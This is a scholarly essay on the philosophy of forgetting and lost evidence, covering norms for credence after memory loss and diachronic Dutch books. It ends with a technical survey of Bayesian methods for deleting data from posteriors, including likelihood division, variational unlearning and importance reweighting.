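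A defender of Hedden could say that the process by which the man lost the study was faulty, though his beliefs afterwards are fine. But it is hard to call the process faulty without comparing his states of mind at two times. Carr's opponents will ask how this man differs from someone who simply forgets. Carr suggests that discarding evidence may differ psychologically from forgetting it, but doesn't say how.

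In another of Carr's cases, which doesn't involve self-serving bias, a woman's credences are coherent and fit her evidence at every moment, but they change at random. A minute ago she would have said she came from Orlando, now she would say Paris, and in a minute she would say Guelph. At each moment she meets every requirement Hedden could set, but she is clearly doing worse than someone whose opinions are stable. If her evidence is what she knows, it changes too, but only because her beliefs do, so the change in evidence hardly counts in her favour.

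### Whether past evidence still counts

Carr's alternative is a norm called diachronic evidentialism, on which people should change their beliefs only by updating on new evidence. A person's evidence then includes everything she has received, whether or not she can recall it. Nobody lives up to this, but Carr points out that nobody believes every logical consequence of her beliefs either, and philosophers still treat that as an ideal. An ideal can also be supplemented with rules for people who fall short of it, as in traffic law. Drivers should avoid speeding tickets, but those who get one should pay it, and those who don't pay should go to court. Similarly, people should be coherent both over time and at each moment, and those who can't manage both should at least be coherent now.

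Losing evidence sometimes looks worthwhile. Christensen imagines a device that replaces your credences on a topic with those of someone better informed, so that you gain what she knows but lose what only you know. Carr gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of landing heads. You learn that it landed heads, and a colleague learns whether it is fair. If we again measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, now summed over the possible combinations of bias and outcome, you expect an inaccuracy of 0.48 from your own credences and only 0.275 from your colleague's, even though you don't know what your colleague's credences are. You would do better to swap. If the coin had landed tails, the figures would be about 0.44 and 0.71, and you should refuse, because tails is good evidence that the coin is fair.

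Carr leaves two responses open. A strict norm would forbid any change that isn't a response to new evidence, so the swap might be useful but wouldn't be epistemically rational. A more liberal norm would allow changes that maximise expected accuracy. It would permit the swap but would not permit the loss of the study, because the man who lost it gained nothing in return.

In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Brian Weatherson (2015) also argues that the past matters, but his reason is that memory preserves evidence rather than producing it. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, although he doesn't remember the event or how he heard about it. On his view, his evidence is the fact that they won, which he acquired in 2005 and still has, rather than the present fact that he seems to remember it.

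Weatherson's main argument uses a variant of Shangri-La in which travellers first choose between two yeast spreads, Vegemite and Marmite. Those who choose Vegemite go by the mountains and keep their memories intact. For those who choose Marmite, the guardians toss a coin to decide the route. Anyone who goes by the sea is given false memories of the mountains, of choosing Vegemite and of having always preferred it. Sati chooses Vegemite, while Joe chooses Marmite and goes by the sea. They arrive in matching states of mind. Weatherson thinks that Sati knows which way she came, but that Joe shouldn't be very confident that he came by the mountains. If rational belief depends only on evidence, Sati and Joe must have different evidence because of their different pasts.

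This argument will persuade only those who share Weatherson's opinion of Joe. Joe has no reason to doubt his memory, and many philosophers would call him reasonable but unlucky, as they would a person deceived about the external world. Weatherson has another argument that doesn't depend on Joe. Suppose that an apparent memory supports a belief only if you also have reason to think your memory reliable. Your reasons would have to come from its past record, which you can know about only by remembering it, so no apparent memory could ever support a belief. Weatherson acknowledges that this doesn't refute the view that an apparent memory is reason enough when there are no grounds for doubt.

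On Weatherson's view, a fact remains part of your evidence only if you knew it at the time, haven't forgotten it since, and haven't gained significant evidence against it or good reason to distrust your memory. If you have completely forgotten a fact, it is no longer part of your evidence, whereas on Carr's strict norm it still is.

### The forgotten draw

In the urn example, the agent drew red, red and black, and reached a credence of 0.7 that it had urn A, the mostly red one. Suppose it now forgets the colour of the second ball and its earlier credence of 0.7. Ur-prior conditionalisation uses only the draws it still remembers, one red and one black. These cancel, so its credence in A should be up(A | red, black) = 0.5.

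Hedden's rule gives the same result, provided that 0.5 is the rational prior for A. Generalized Conditionalization does too, if we compare the agent's present state with its state at any time before the second draw. On Bradley's advice, the agent returns to the credence it had just before the second draw, which was 0.7 because it had seen one red ball. Stopping there would ignore the black ball that came afterwards, so the agent must then update on that ball, which brings its credence to 0.5.

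All of this assumes the agent was equally likely to forget a red ball and a black one. If it were twice as likely to forget a red one, the gap in its memory would be weak evidence that the ball was red, and its credence in A should be about 0.57.

Carr's strict norm requires a credence of 0.7, because the agent has received no new evidence about the urn and the second red ball is still part of its evidence. An agent that can't meet this standard should at least be coherent now, which presumably means a credence of 0.5. Weatherson's view also supports 0.5, since he doesn't count forgotten facts as evidence.

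Now suppose that the agent forgets the second ball but remembers that its credence after three draws was 0.7. Every one of these views can arrive at 0.7 in this third case, but for different reasons. An agent that follows ur-prior conditionalisation treats the old credence as a piece of present evidence. It knows that it drew a red first and a black third, and that correct updating leads to 0.7 if the second ball was red and to 0.3 if it was black. The remembered figure therefore reveals a red ball. If there is a chance r that the figure is right, and the true figure was 0.3 whenever it is wrong, its credence should be

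cr(A) = r × 0.7 + (1 − r) × 0.3

With r at 0.9 that comes to 0.66, and with r at 0.5 the memory is worthless and the credence is back at 0.5.

The agent mustn't treat the old credence as independent evidence, because it already reflects the draws that the agent still remembers. If the agent had forgotten the black ball instead, the two reds alone would support a credence of 0.845. Multiplying those odds by the old credence's odds of 7 to 3 would give a credence of about 0.93. The correct credence is 0.7, because the old credence could be 0.7 after two reds only if the third ball was black.

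For Hedden, the agent's past credence has the same standing as the opinion of another person who saw the draws, so the agent needs some reason to think its past self was reliable. Carr's strict norm gives 0.7 without any inference from the old figure, since the second draw still counts. But the norm also requires the agent to remember the draw itself, so an agent that has only the figure has the right credence but is still not ideal. Epistemic conservatism, by contrast, lets people keep a belief after forgetting the evidence for it. Weatherson's view is harder to apply, because on his account memory preserves knowledge, and an agent with a credence of 0.7 doesn't know that it has urn A. But it may have known that its three draws supported 0.7, and that fact could survive as evidence after the second draw is lost.

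Wolfgang Spohn treats forgetting as one of several unfavourable changes in a person's opinions. *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* proposes a rule for rearranging beliefs after such changes. His German essay on forgotten reasons, *Das Problem der vergessenen Gründe*, is closer to the third urn case. It generalises van Fraassen's principles about how people's credences should relate to their opinions about those credences, and uses the result to explain how a belief can remain reasonable after its grounds are forgotten. To do this, Spohn has to distinguish reasons in general from evidence in particular, and he ends by defending the principle that there should be no belief without evidence.

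An agent that keeps a conclusion without its reasons will also have trouble correcting it. Weatherson discusses a case from Gilbert Harman in which Karen draws a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence, forgets the evidence, and later learns something that discredits that evidence. She keeps the belief because she no longer knows what it was based on. Harman considers this rational because people can't keep track of their grounds for everything they believe, and Weatherson agrees that Karen isn't required to. The urn agent would be in a similar position if it had kept only the 0.7 and forgotten all three draws. If it then learned that the second ball was misread, it should discount that draw, but it wouldn't know whether to raise or lower its credence.

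## Whether forgetting exposes an agent to certain losses

One long-standing test of how someone changes her beliefs is whether a bookmaker could guarantee a profit by betting against her. Philosophers have used this test to argue for conditionalisation, and people who forget seem to fail it.

### The betting argument for conditionalisation

The test treats a credence as a price. If your credence in rain is 0.6, you regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and you should be willing to buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets that you regard as individually fair but that together guarantee you a loss. In a Dutch strategy, the bets come at different times.

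David Lewis devised a Dutch strategy against people who plan to respond to evidence in some way other than conditionalising, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets it out as three bets. Suppose a woman thinks it 50% likely that her barometer will fall, and her credence in rain given a fall is 0.6. Conditionalisation would take her to 0.6 when she sees it fall, but her policy is to go to 0.8. The bookmaker knows this and does the following:

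1. Before she looks, he pays her 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. They will cancel the sale if the barometer hasn't fallen.
2. He also offers her an even bet, which she takes, on the barometer itself. She wins 10 cents if it has fallen and loses 10 cents if it hasn't.
3. If it has fallen, he sells her a rain ticket for 80 cents.

If the barometer has fallen, the payouts on the two rain tickets cancel out, and she has lost 20 cents on the tickets and won 10 on the side bet. If it hasn't fallen, she has lost only the 10 cents on the side bet. Either way she is 10 cents down. If her policy were to go below 0.6, the bookmaker would reverse the two rain trades and keep the side bet the same. If she had planned to conditionalise, she would have sold and bought the rain ticket at the same price. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that no such strategy works against a conditionaliser in a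 case of this kind.

The bookmaker needs no information that the agent lacks, so the agent could have worked out the loss from her own opinions and policy. Many philosophers therefore take such losses as a sign that a person's beliefs don't fit together over time.

David Christensen sees no reason why one person's earlier and later beliefs should have to fit together any better than two people's beliefs do. A bookmaker can profit from any two people whose credences differ by taking a bet with each, and nobody concludes that either is irrational. Briggs replies that people couldn't plan or draw inferences if their earlier and later selves were as independent as two strangers. On this view, coherence over time allows people to change their minds, but not to adopt policies for changing them that make no sense given their current beliefs.

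### A ticket on a forgotten coin

A woman sees a fair coin land heads, so her credence in heads is 1 and she pays $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it landed heads. Later she forgets the result, her credence goes back to 0.5, and she sells the ticket back for 50 cents. If she had seen tails, she would have lost the same 50 cents on a tails ticket.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
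| Buys the winning ticket | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Forgets, and sells it back | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Net | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

Each trade seems fair to her when she makes it, yet she loses 50 cents however the coin lands. The bookmaker could also sell at 99 cents and buy back at 51, which would make both trades attractive to her and still earn the bookmaker 48 cents. If she forgets only sometimes, then at the original prices she breaks even when she remembers, so she risks a loss with no chance of a gain.

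But the ticket is itself evidence. If she remembers that she saw the coin, and knows that she pays a dollar only for a certainty, then a heads ticket in her purse tells her that the coin landed heads. She shouldn't sell it for less than $1, even if it is in a sealed envelope and she can't read which side it names. To lose the full 50 cents, she must also have forgotten how she came to buy it. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she bought it after seeing the coin and that she bought it before the toss, when she might have picked either side. Then

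cr(heads | heads ticket) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

and she loses only 25 cents. The guardians of Shangri-La would have the same difficulty. A traveller who bet on her road while walking by the Sea would arrive with memories of the Mountains and a ticket for the Sea, so the guardians would have to replace the ticket as well.

The bookmaker could keep the first ticket and all record of the sale, wait until she has forgotten, and then sell her a ticket on the losing side for 50 cents. To do that, he has to remember how the coin landed. Leaving instructions with his clerk would just be another way of storing that information. If he has forgotten too and picks a side at random, half the time he will sell her a winning ticket for half its value. If he remembers, and she knows that he always offers the losing side, she can infer the result from his offer. So he can be sure of a profit only by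 using information that she has lost, and Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that falling victim to insider trading doesn't by itself make someone irrational.

### Deferring to the better-informed self

Insurers profit from people's dislike of risk, and Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, asks why no industry profits from forgetful people in the same way if they really are open to guaranteed losses. People who learn things seem just as exposed. Suppose that on Sunday a man has a credence of 0.5 that Monday will be cloudy, and pays £5 for a ticket that returns £10 if it isn't. A forecast then raises his credence to 0.9, and he pays £9 for a ticket that returns £11 if it is cloudy. He will lose £3 if Monday is cloudy and £4 if it isn't, but the second bet was still sensible because it cut his expected loss from £4 to £3.10.

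Christensen concludes from cases like this that a sure loss over time is not a sign of irrationality, since only someone who never changed his mind could avoid the risk. Bradley thinks such a loss is still a bad sign when it comes from what he calls an explicit Dutch strategy, in which the bettor knows at every stage the stakes and odds of all the other bets and that they belong to a Dutch strategy.

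Learners can avoid losing to explicit Dutch strategies by deferring to their better-informed later selves. If the man had known on Sunday what odds he would accept after the forecast, he would have known that his credence in cloud was about to rise. He should then have raised it at once and refused the first bet. People who forget can avoid losing by deferring to an earlier self. If the woman knows that selling her ticket for 50 cents would complete a Dutch strategy, she can work out that she valued it more highly when she knew more. She should then raise her credence and keep the ticket.

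A person is open to an explicit strategy only if neither their earlier nor their later self defers to the other. A religious convert may think his old credences were foolish, while his old self foresaw the conversion and thought the new ones foolish. He can know every detail of both bets and still take them, each time to reduce the loss he expects from the other. Bradley therefore proposes that a person is coherent over time when their earlier and later selves agree on which of them is better placed to judge, and the other defers to it. Unlike a requirement to conditionalise, this allows for both learning and forgetting.

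He applies the proposal to philosophers who hold that people have less evidence when more is at stake. On their view, a woman on a Ferris wheel may have evidence that her seatbelt will hold when she is near the ground but lack it at the top. Bob Beddor had defended this view by comparing her to someone who forgets. But she doesn't think her judgement has got worse on the way up, so she has no reason to defer to her earlier self, who was ready to lean out. If she deferred, she would lean out at the top, which the view was supposed to rule out.

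Bradley's account shows that a forgetful person who knows about the whole series of bets won't complete it. But if she has also forgotten the first bet, she still loses the 50 cents.

### Conditionalisers can lose money too

Gallow argues that the betting argument fails even for people who only gain evidence. He sets it out with four premises, which are roughly these:

1. When the things you might learn exclude one another, every rule for updating except conditionalisation exposes you to a Dutch strategy.
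2. In those cases conditionalisation doesn't expose you to one.
3. Ideally rational people follow some rule for updating.
4. Ideally rational people are not exposed to Dutch strategies.

It follows that ideally rational people conditionalise in cases like the barometer, which either falls or doesn't. The conclusion doesn't extend to cases where the things they might learn overlap, and in some of those cases conditionalising itself loses money.

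In Gallow's example, people queue to enter a room containing a green cube, a blue sphere or a green sphere. Some groups find the room dark and can only feel the object's shape, while others find it lit and can only see its colour. A truthful friend who has just come out tells one participant that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere. Suppose her credence in each of the three possibilities is 1/3. Learning "green" rules out the blue sphere and learning "sphere" rules out the green cube, so either way conditionalising raises her credence in a green sphere to 1/2. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from her for $2 beforehand that pays $6 if the object is a green sphere, then sell it back to her for $3 afterwards, so she loses $1 whatever she learns.

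Bradley's remedy doesn't seem to help her. If she defers to her later self and raises her credence to 1/2 in advance, conditionalising will raise it to 2/3. If she starts at 2/3, it will rise to 4/5, and so on. The bookmaker also makes the same offers whichever fact she learns, so she gains no information from them.

Gallow then adds two more participants with the same credences. One hears that she will learn "green" or "blue", the other that she will learn "cube" or "sphere". Each participant's two possibilities exclude one another, so to avoid a Dutch strategy the first must conditionalise if she learns "green", and the second if she learns "sphere". If the right response to evidence depends only on one's earlier credences and the evidence itself, the original participant must respond to each fact as they do, and she will lose her dollar. Conditionalisation, as usually understood, makes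 this assumption, so anyone who accepts it as a general rule must give up the premise that ideally rational people are never exposed to Dutch strategies. Gallow therefore calls the argument for conditionalisation invalid.

A defender could say that the participant learns more than "green", because she also learns that "green" is what she learned. This rules out that she learned "sphere", so the possibilities no longer overlap. If a green sphere was equally likely to yield either fact, her credence in it should stay at 1/3, and she loses nothing. Gallow replies that people can't always tell what their evidence is, and one of his reasons concerns memory. Suppose someone has tampered with a man's memory, so that he seems to remember something false. This false claim isn't part of his evidence, but he can't tell that it isn't, because memory normally preserves evidence and he has no sign that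 his is abnormal.

If Gallow is right, a conditionaliser can't fault someone for forgetting just because it can cost her money. Matthias Hild keeps the premise about Dutch strategies by restricting conditionalisation to mutually exclusive possibilities. But Gallow counts a person as exposed only if a bookmaker who knows no more than she does could exploit her, and the forgotten coin case doesn't meet that condition.

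### Planning for accuracy

Several philosophers assess updating plans by their expected accuracy instead of money. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that conditionalising is the most accurate plan on average. Schoenfield (2017) examines their argument and, as Gallow reports, prefers a plan of conditionalising on the fact that one has learned E. Conditionalising this way kept the participant's credence at 1/3. Zendejas Medina's *Just as Planned* (2023) uses a different principle about what it takes to carry out a plan to give a new accuracy argument for ordinary conditionalisation.

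Those arguments concern people who gain evidence. For people who lose it, Schwarz considers only plans that a person could still carry out after the loss. A traveller whose beliefs the gate will erase should therefore plan before the toss to have a credence of 1/2. The same applies to the forgotten coin. If inaccuracy is measured by squared distance from the truth, someone who will remember the result can plan for an inaccuracy of 0, while someone who will forget it can expect 0.25 at best.

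A traveller already on the Mountain road would do better to plan to stay certain that she took it. Schwarz thinks she would then still know which road she had taken, though arguably she would no longer have any evidence of it. But he calls this plan irrational because it uses information that an ur-prior lacks, as if someone better informed had set her credences for her.

Accuracy may not give everyone a justification for ur-prior conditionalisation, the rule under which lost evidence stops affecting beliefs. Das (2018) argues in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that any such justification must assume that people can rationally be certain, before they have any evidence, that their evidence will always be true and that they will always be able to tell what it is. That assumption conflicts with the view that evidence can include facts about the outside world, a view Weatherson applies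 to the 2005 World Series. The assumption is also least plausible for people with unreliable memories.

### A fault or a handicap

Briggs divides Dutch books into those that reveal incoherence and those that reveal only self-doubt. A Dutch book reveals incoherence if the bets would lose in every possible situation, and only self-doubt if they would lose just in the situations where the bettor has the beliefs that lead her to accept them. The barometer bets reveal incoherence. The standard Dutch strategy against people who violate the reflection principle reveals only that they suspect they will be incoherent later, which can be entirely reasonable. In an example Briggs takes from William Talbott, you are certain you are eating spaghetti, but you expect to forget this and remember only that you have spaghetti for one dinner in ten. The reflection principle requires you to lower your credence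 to 0.1 now. Following the principle here would be a mistake, even though someone could sell you a bet that you had spaghetti for $1 now and buy it back for 10 cents later.

Under Briggs's test, an agent is at fault for having a policy of departing from conditionalisation, but not for expecting to forget. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) supports this distinction. The betting argument for reflection works only if the bookmaker has infallible access to the bettor's credences, but people who follow any updating rule other than conditionalisation face a sure loss even without that assumption. So we can't defend the woman with the barometer by objecting that the bookmaker knows too much.

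They do help the woman who forgot the coin. The woman with the barometer could have avoided her loss by using a credence she already had, the 0.6 for rain given a fall. When the other woman sells, she has no evidence left that the coin landed heads, unless the ticket itself is evidence, in which case her mistake is to ignore it. Her 50-cent loss is the difference between the ticket's value to someone who knows the result and its value to someone who doesn't, so it measures what forgetting cost her and doesn't show that she is irrational.

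The size of a loss doesn't show whether someone is at fault for losing evidence. In Carr's example, a man loses all trace of a study that counted against his views on capital punishment. Suppose the study had lowered his credence that it deters crime from 0.9 to 0.6, and losing the study returns him to 0.9. He could sell a ticket that pays $1 if capital punishment deters crime for 60 cents, then buy it back for 90. He would lose 30 cents whether he had innocently forgotten the study or his mind had got rid of it because it was unwelcome. His response to seeing the receipt for the first sale would distinguish the two explanations. If he had merely forgotten, he should take the receipt as a sign that he once knew something relevant, and lower his credence. If he refused to, he would be incoherent by Bradley's test.

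## Removing data from a Bayesian posterior

The urn agent could recover from a lost draw by starting again from its prior, because it had only two other draws to update on. Starting again takes far longer for a statistical model fitted to two million flight records, and it is impossible if the other records no longer exist. Statisticians have therefore looked for a way to work backwards from an agent's present credences to the ones it would have had without a particular data point.

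### Dividing out a likelihood

An agent's posterior is its set of credences after taking the data into account, and the likelihood of some data under a hypothesis H is the probability that H gives those data. Let D be the data to delete and R the data to retain. By conditionalisation,

cr(H | R, D) ∝ cr(H) × p(R | H) × p(D | H)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent works out the right-hand side for each hypothesis and scales the results to sum to 1. The formula assumes that once we know which hypothesis is true, R gives no further information about D. This holds for balls that go back into the urn after each draw. The first two factors on the right would give the posterior on R alone, so we can recover that posterior by dividing out the third:

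cr(H | R) ∝ cr(H | R, D) / p(D | H)

The result is the leave-data-out posterior, the beliefs a Bayesian would hold if the deleted data had never been used.

After drawing red, red and black, the urn agent has odds of 7:3 in favour of urn A. The second red ball had a probability of 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B, a likelihood ratio of 7:3. To delete that ball, the agent divides its odds by this ratio, which gives 1:1, or a credence of 0.5. Conditionalising the original prior on the remaining red and black gives the same answer, because the two cancel. Ur-prior conditionalisation also requires this credence. If the agent deletes the black ball instead, it divides 7:3 by 3:7, which gives odds of 49:9, or a credence of 0.845, the same as after drawing two reds.

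The method's main advantage is that this calculation doesn't use the retained draws. But the agent has to know exactly what it is deleting, because it must divide by the likelihood of that data. It can't compute that likelihood if it finds only a gap in its record.

Some models make exact deletion easy. In Bayesian linear regression, which fits a line to data, the posterior depends on the data only through a few running totals, so deleting a record means subtracting its share from each total. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) uses this property to obtain the same posterior as recalculating from the retained data. In Bayesian linear regression, a deletion can only make the agent less certain. In other models it can make the agent more confident, as when the urn agent deletes the black ball and becomes more confident of A.

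### Deletion in steps and all at once

Arnold Zellner showed in 1988 that Bayes' theorem is the one way of combining a prior with data that neither loses information nor invents any. Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, prove a matching result for taking data out. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of credences, q, is from another, p. For each hypothesis, take the logarithm of q's credence divided by p's, then average these logarithms using q's credences as weights:

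KL(q ‖ p) = sum over H of q(H) × log(q(H) / p(H))

The divergence is 0 when the two sets match and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p generally changes it.

Montcho and colleagues define an information-deletion loss for any credences the agent might adopt after a deletion. The loss is the information in the output minus the information in the input, where the input is the full posterior with the deleted data's log-likelihood subtracted. This equals the divergence between the proposed credences and the leave-data-out posterior, so only the leave-data-out posterior has a loss of 0. If the urn agent deleted its second draw but kept its credence at 0.7, its loss would be 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. This is a fairly weak argument for the rule, because subtracting a log-likelihood from the input already amounts to dividing by the likelihood.

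Their second result assumes less. It applies to agents that learn from a loss function, a score for how badly each hypothesis fits the data, instead of a likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker had worked out in 2016 how such an agent should learn:

cr_new(H) ∝ cr_old(H) × exp(−w × loss(H))

The number w is a learning rate, which sets how much weight data get relative to the prior. To delete data, the agent balances staying close to its current credences against raising its credence in the hypotheses that the deleted data disfavored. Montcho and colleagues consider a broad family of divergences for measuring closeness, and require that deleting two items in turn give the same result as deleting both at once. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only one in the family that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

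To see why, suppose there are two hypotheses and the agent instead measures closeness by the squared change in each credence, divided by the old credence. It starts at 0.5 and deletes two items, each of which gave the first hypothesis a loss 1.6 higher than the second. Deleting them in turn raises its credence in the first hypothesis to 0.7 and then 0.868, whereas deleting them together raises it to 0.9. For the two results to agree, the measure has to turn products into sums, because losses add across items while changes in the odds multiply. The logarithm is the only continuous function that does this. Agreement is a reasonable requirement for anybody who handles deletion requests, since requests arrive one at a time and the final beliefs shouldn't depend on how someone batched them.

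The deletion rule that follows is

cr_new(H) ∝ cr_old(H) × exp(v × loss of the deleted data under H)

Coherence between steps doesn't determine the deletion rate, v, so Montcho and colleagues also require that an agent that deletes everything it has learned return to its prior. This means v must equal the learning rate, w. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1, the rule reduces to dividing the posterior by the likelihood of the deleted data.

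An agent that underweights evidence when learning it will overcorrect if it later deletes that evidence at full strength. Edwards found that people revise their opinions too little. An urn agent with w = 0.5 would do the same, and its credence would reach only 0.60 after red, red and black. If it then deleted the second red at full strength, with v = 1, its credence would fall to 0.40, even though the remaining red and black cancel. Deleting with v = 0.5 returns its credence to 0.5.

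### Data that depend on one another

Suppose the urn holds ten balls, seven red and three black in A or the reverse in B, and the agent draws without replacement. The draws are now dependent, because each ball removed changes the chances for the rest. Drawing red, red, black gives odds of 3:1 for A, a credence of 0.75. If the agent deletes the second draw by dividing the odds by 7:3 as before, it gets a credence of 0.56. The correct credence is 0.5, because the remaining draws, one red and one black, are as likely under A as under B.

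The correct divisor is the likelihood of the deleted data given both the hypothesis and the retained data. With one red and one black ball known to be out, A has six reds among its remaining eight balls and B has two. The deleted red is therefore three times as likely under A, and dividing the 3:1 odds by 3:1 gives 1:1. Montcho and colleagues state their rule in this more general form, so it doesn't require the data to be independent.

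The drawback is that the calculation again depends on the retained data. The same is true for a series of daily temperatures, where each reading helps to predict its neighbours. According to *Efficient leave-one-out cross-validation for Bayesian non-factorized normal and Student-t models* (2018), the conditional likelihood in models that treat all the data jointly is often impossible to compute, or slow and numerically unstable, but exact formulas exist for a large class of models based on the normal distribution and the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution.

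### Hypotheses that the evidence had ruled out

This example returns to drawing with replacement and adds a third urn, C, in which every ball is red. The agent starts with a credence of 1/3 in each urn and draws red, red, black. The black ball rules out C. The agent then deletes the observation of the black ball, perhaps because it had misread the colour.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After red, red, black | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
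| Black deleted by division | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0/0 |
| Original prior conditionalised on red, red | 0.310 | 0.057 | 0.633 |

C is now the most probable urn, but the division gives 0/0 for it, and an agent that treats this as 0 will be 84.5% confident in A. This is the permanence of certainty again, because the posterior doesn't record how plausible C was before the black ball, so no calculation on the posterior can recover it. Montcho and colleagues define their rule only where the deleted data have a likelihood above zero. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption when it applies the idea to language models.

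Computer scientists ran into this problem in the 1990s in software for Bayesian networks, which store probabilities in linked tables and multiply evidence into them. In *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks*, a copy of a 1995 conference paper, Jensen (2013) points out that once evidence has put zeros into a table, nobody can recover the original values from it. His method leaves the original tables unchanged and stores each finding separately, so a user can withdraw a finding or ask what would follow if it had been different. It never needs more than twice the memory of the fastest method then available, and it seldom takes more than twice as long.

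Darwiche and Provan (2013) describe a program that updates stored products by division in *A Standard Approach for Optimizing Belief Network Inference using Query DAGs*, another copy of a 1990s paper. When a piece of evidence changes, the program divides the old value out of each stored product and multiplies in the new one. If the old value was zero, it can't divide, so it multiplies the separate factors again. Both methods work only if the prior and the other findings have been kept.

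### Approximate posteriors

For most large models nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. Variational inference, a common substitute, picks the distribution closest to the posterior from a simpler family, such as bell curves. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, adapted it to deletion. Their method looks for the distribution q, over the model's parameters θ, that minimises

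average of log p(D | θ) under q + KL(q ‖ full posterior)

Minimizing the first term moves q towards parameter settings under which the deleted data are improbable. The second term keeps q near the existing posterior, which also reflects what the model learned from the retained data. Without the second term, unlearning may lead to what the paper calls catastrophic unlearning, where the model performs much worse than one retrained on the retained data. If the full posterior is exact and q can take any shape, the minimum is reached when q equals the leave-data-out posterior.

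In practice the full posterior is a variational approximation, which tends to be too narrow, giving almost no probability to some settings that are possible under the true posterior. If the deleted data also have a tiny likelihood at those settings, dividing by it turns a small error into a large one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore delete only where the approximation is trustworthy. They choose a threshold λ between 0 and 1 and replace the likelihood of the deleted data with 1 wherever the approximate posterior is no more than λ times its peak, so that the division changes nothing there. The method deletes everywhere at λ = 0 and nowhere at λ = 1.

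They also tried reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions in the divergence. It is less sensitive to λ because it averages over settings drawn from the existing approximation, and those settings seldom come from the unreliable regions.

The first method failed badly without its threshold. On an artificial set of blue and yellow points, the researchers deleted a mostly yellow cluster. At λ = 10⁻⁹ the model came reasonably close to a retrained one, but at λ = 0 it predicted blue with high probability where the yellow points had been. Reverse KL worked well on this set even at λ = 0. The researchers also deleted 100,000 records from a set of about two million flights. The divergence from the retrained model was 4,344 before deletion. At λ = 10⁻¹³ the first method reduced it to 1,943 and reverse KL to 367.

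A test on photographs of clothing is less informative than its high agreement rate suggests, because the deleted images were a random sample and the remaining ones contained nearly all the same information. After 10,000 of the 60,000 training images were deleted, the reverse KL model agreed with a retrained model on 99.34% of 10,000 test images, but it also agreed with the original model on 99.22%. It had switched from the original model's answer to the retrained model's on only 12 images.

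Later work has extended the variational approach to much larger models. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images, but the method needs several independent training checkpoints to estimate how uncertain each parameter is. It also minimises a lower bound on its real objective, with no general guarantee that the objective falls too.

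### How approximate deletion goes wrong

Dividing an exact posterior by the likelihood of data it really contains always gives a valid set of credences. Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, showed that an approximate posterior offers no such assurance. In their simplest example a model has a single unknown number, θ, with a prior proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + 1.5θ²). Two observations have likelihoods exp(−(θ + 1)²) and exp(−(θ − 1)²). Multiplying all three gives a posterior proportional to

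exp(−θ⁴ − 0.5θ²)

The Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve at the posterior's peak, keeps only exp(−0.5θ²). Each likelihood falls off faster than that, so dividing by either one leaves a function that grows without limit as θ moves away from 0. Its integral is infinite, so no scaling can make it a probability distribution. Dividing the exact posterior would have given a valid distribution, because the θ⁴ term that the approximation drops keeps the tails small.

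The same paper describes what happens when someone deletes a data point that the model never saw. In a linear regression with five observations, removing all five correctly restores the prior. Removing a sixth that was never there gives a meaningless posterior, and for some points no valid posterior. A mistaken deletion request can also give an agent false evidence. An urn agent that divided out a red ball it never drew would multiply its odds by 3/7, as if it had drawn a black one.

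Rawat and colleagues also trained a small neural network on 300 points from a noisy sine wave and then deleted the middle 200. A network that had never seen those points would be uncertain about the values between the two remaining clusters. The results of both the Laplace and the variational methods depended heavily on tuning. With weak restraints, the methods produced networks that assigned the deleted points extremely low probability instead of being uncertain about them. In one variational run, the fitted curve also missed one of the remaining clusters.

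Errors can accumulate over repeated deletions, since each deletion starts from the result of the last. If the developers used the data to tune the prior, the deleted items also influenced the prior, and dividing out their likelihood won't remove that influence. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) showed that updating an approximate posterior exactly on new data requires a correction for every past item and for the prior. Exact deletion presumably needs those corrections too, which would again require the retained data.

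### Sampled posteriors

One can also represent a posterior as a long list of parameter settings, called draws, in which each setting appears in proportion to its probability. Markov chain Monte Carlo is the standard way to produce such a list. To remove an observation, one can weight each draw by 1 divided by the observation's likelihood under that draw. Statisticians have done this since the 1990s for cross-validation, where they leave out each observation in turn and check how well the model predicts it.

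Reweighting becomes unreliable when the removed observation was very unlikely under some draws, because those draws receive enormous weights. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) gives an example with bell-curve likelihoods in which the weights for a single removed observation have infinite variance, so a handful of draws can dominate the result. The usual repair is to smooth the largest weights and estimate how heavy their tail is. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested this repair on 37 combinations of models and data sets. They conclude that the total over all left-out items can be trusted only if the tail estimate is below 0.7 for every item. Above that level, the long-standing advice is to refit the model without the item. The shortcut therefore tends to fail for the data whose deletion changes beliefs most.

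*Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference* (Fu, He and Tao, 2022) proposed moving the draws instead of weighting them. The method estimates how far the deleted data had pulled the posterior and shifts every draw back by that amount. Its criterion for success, ε-knowledge removal, is that the divergence between the shifted distribution and the one that retraining would give is at most ε.

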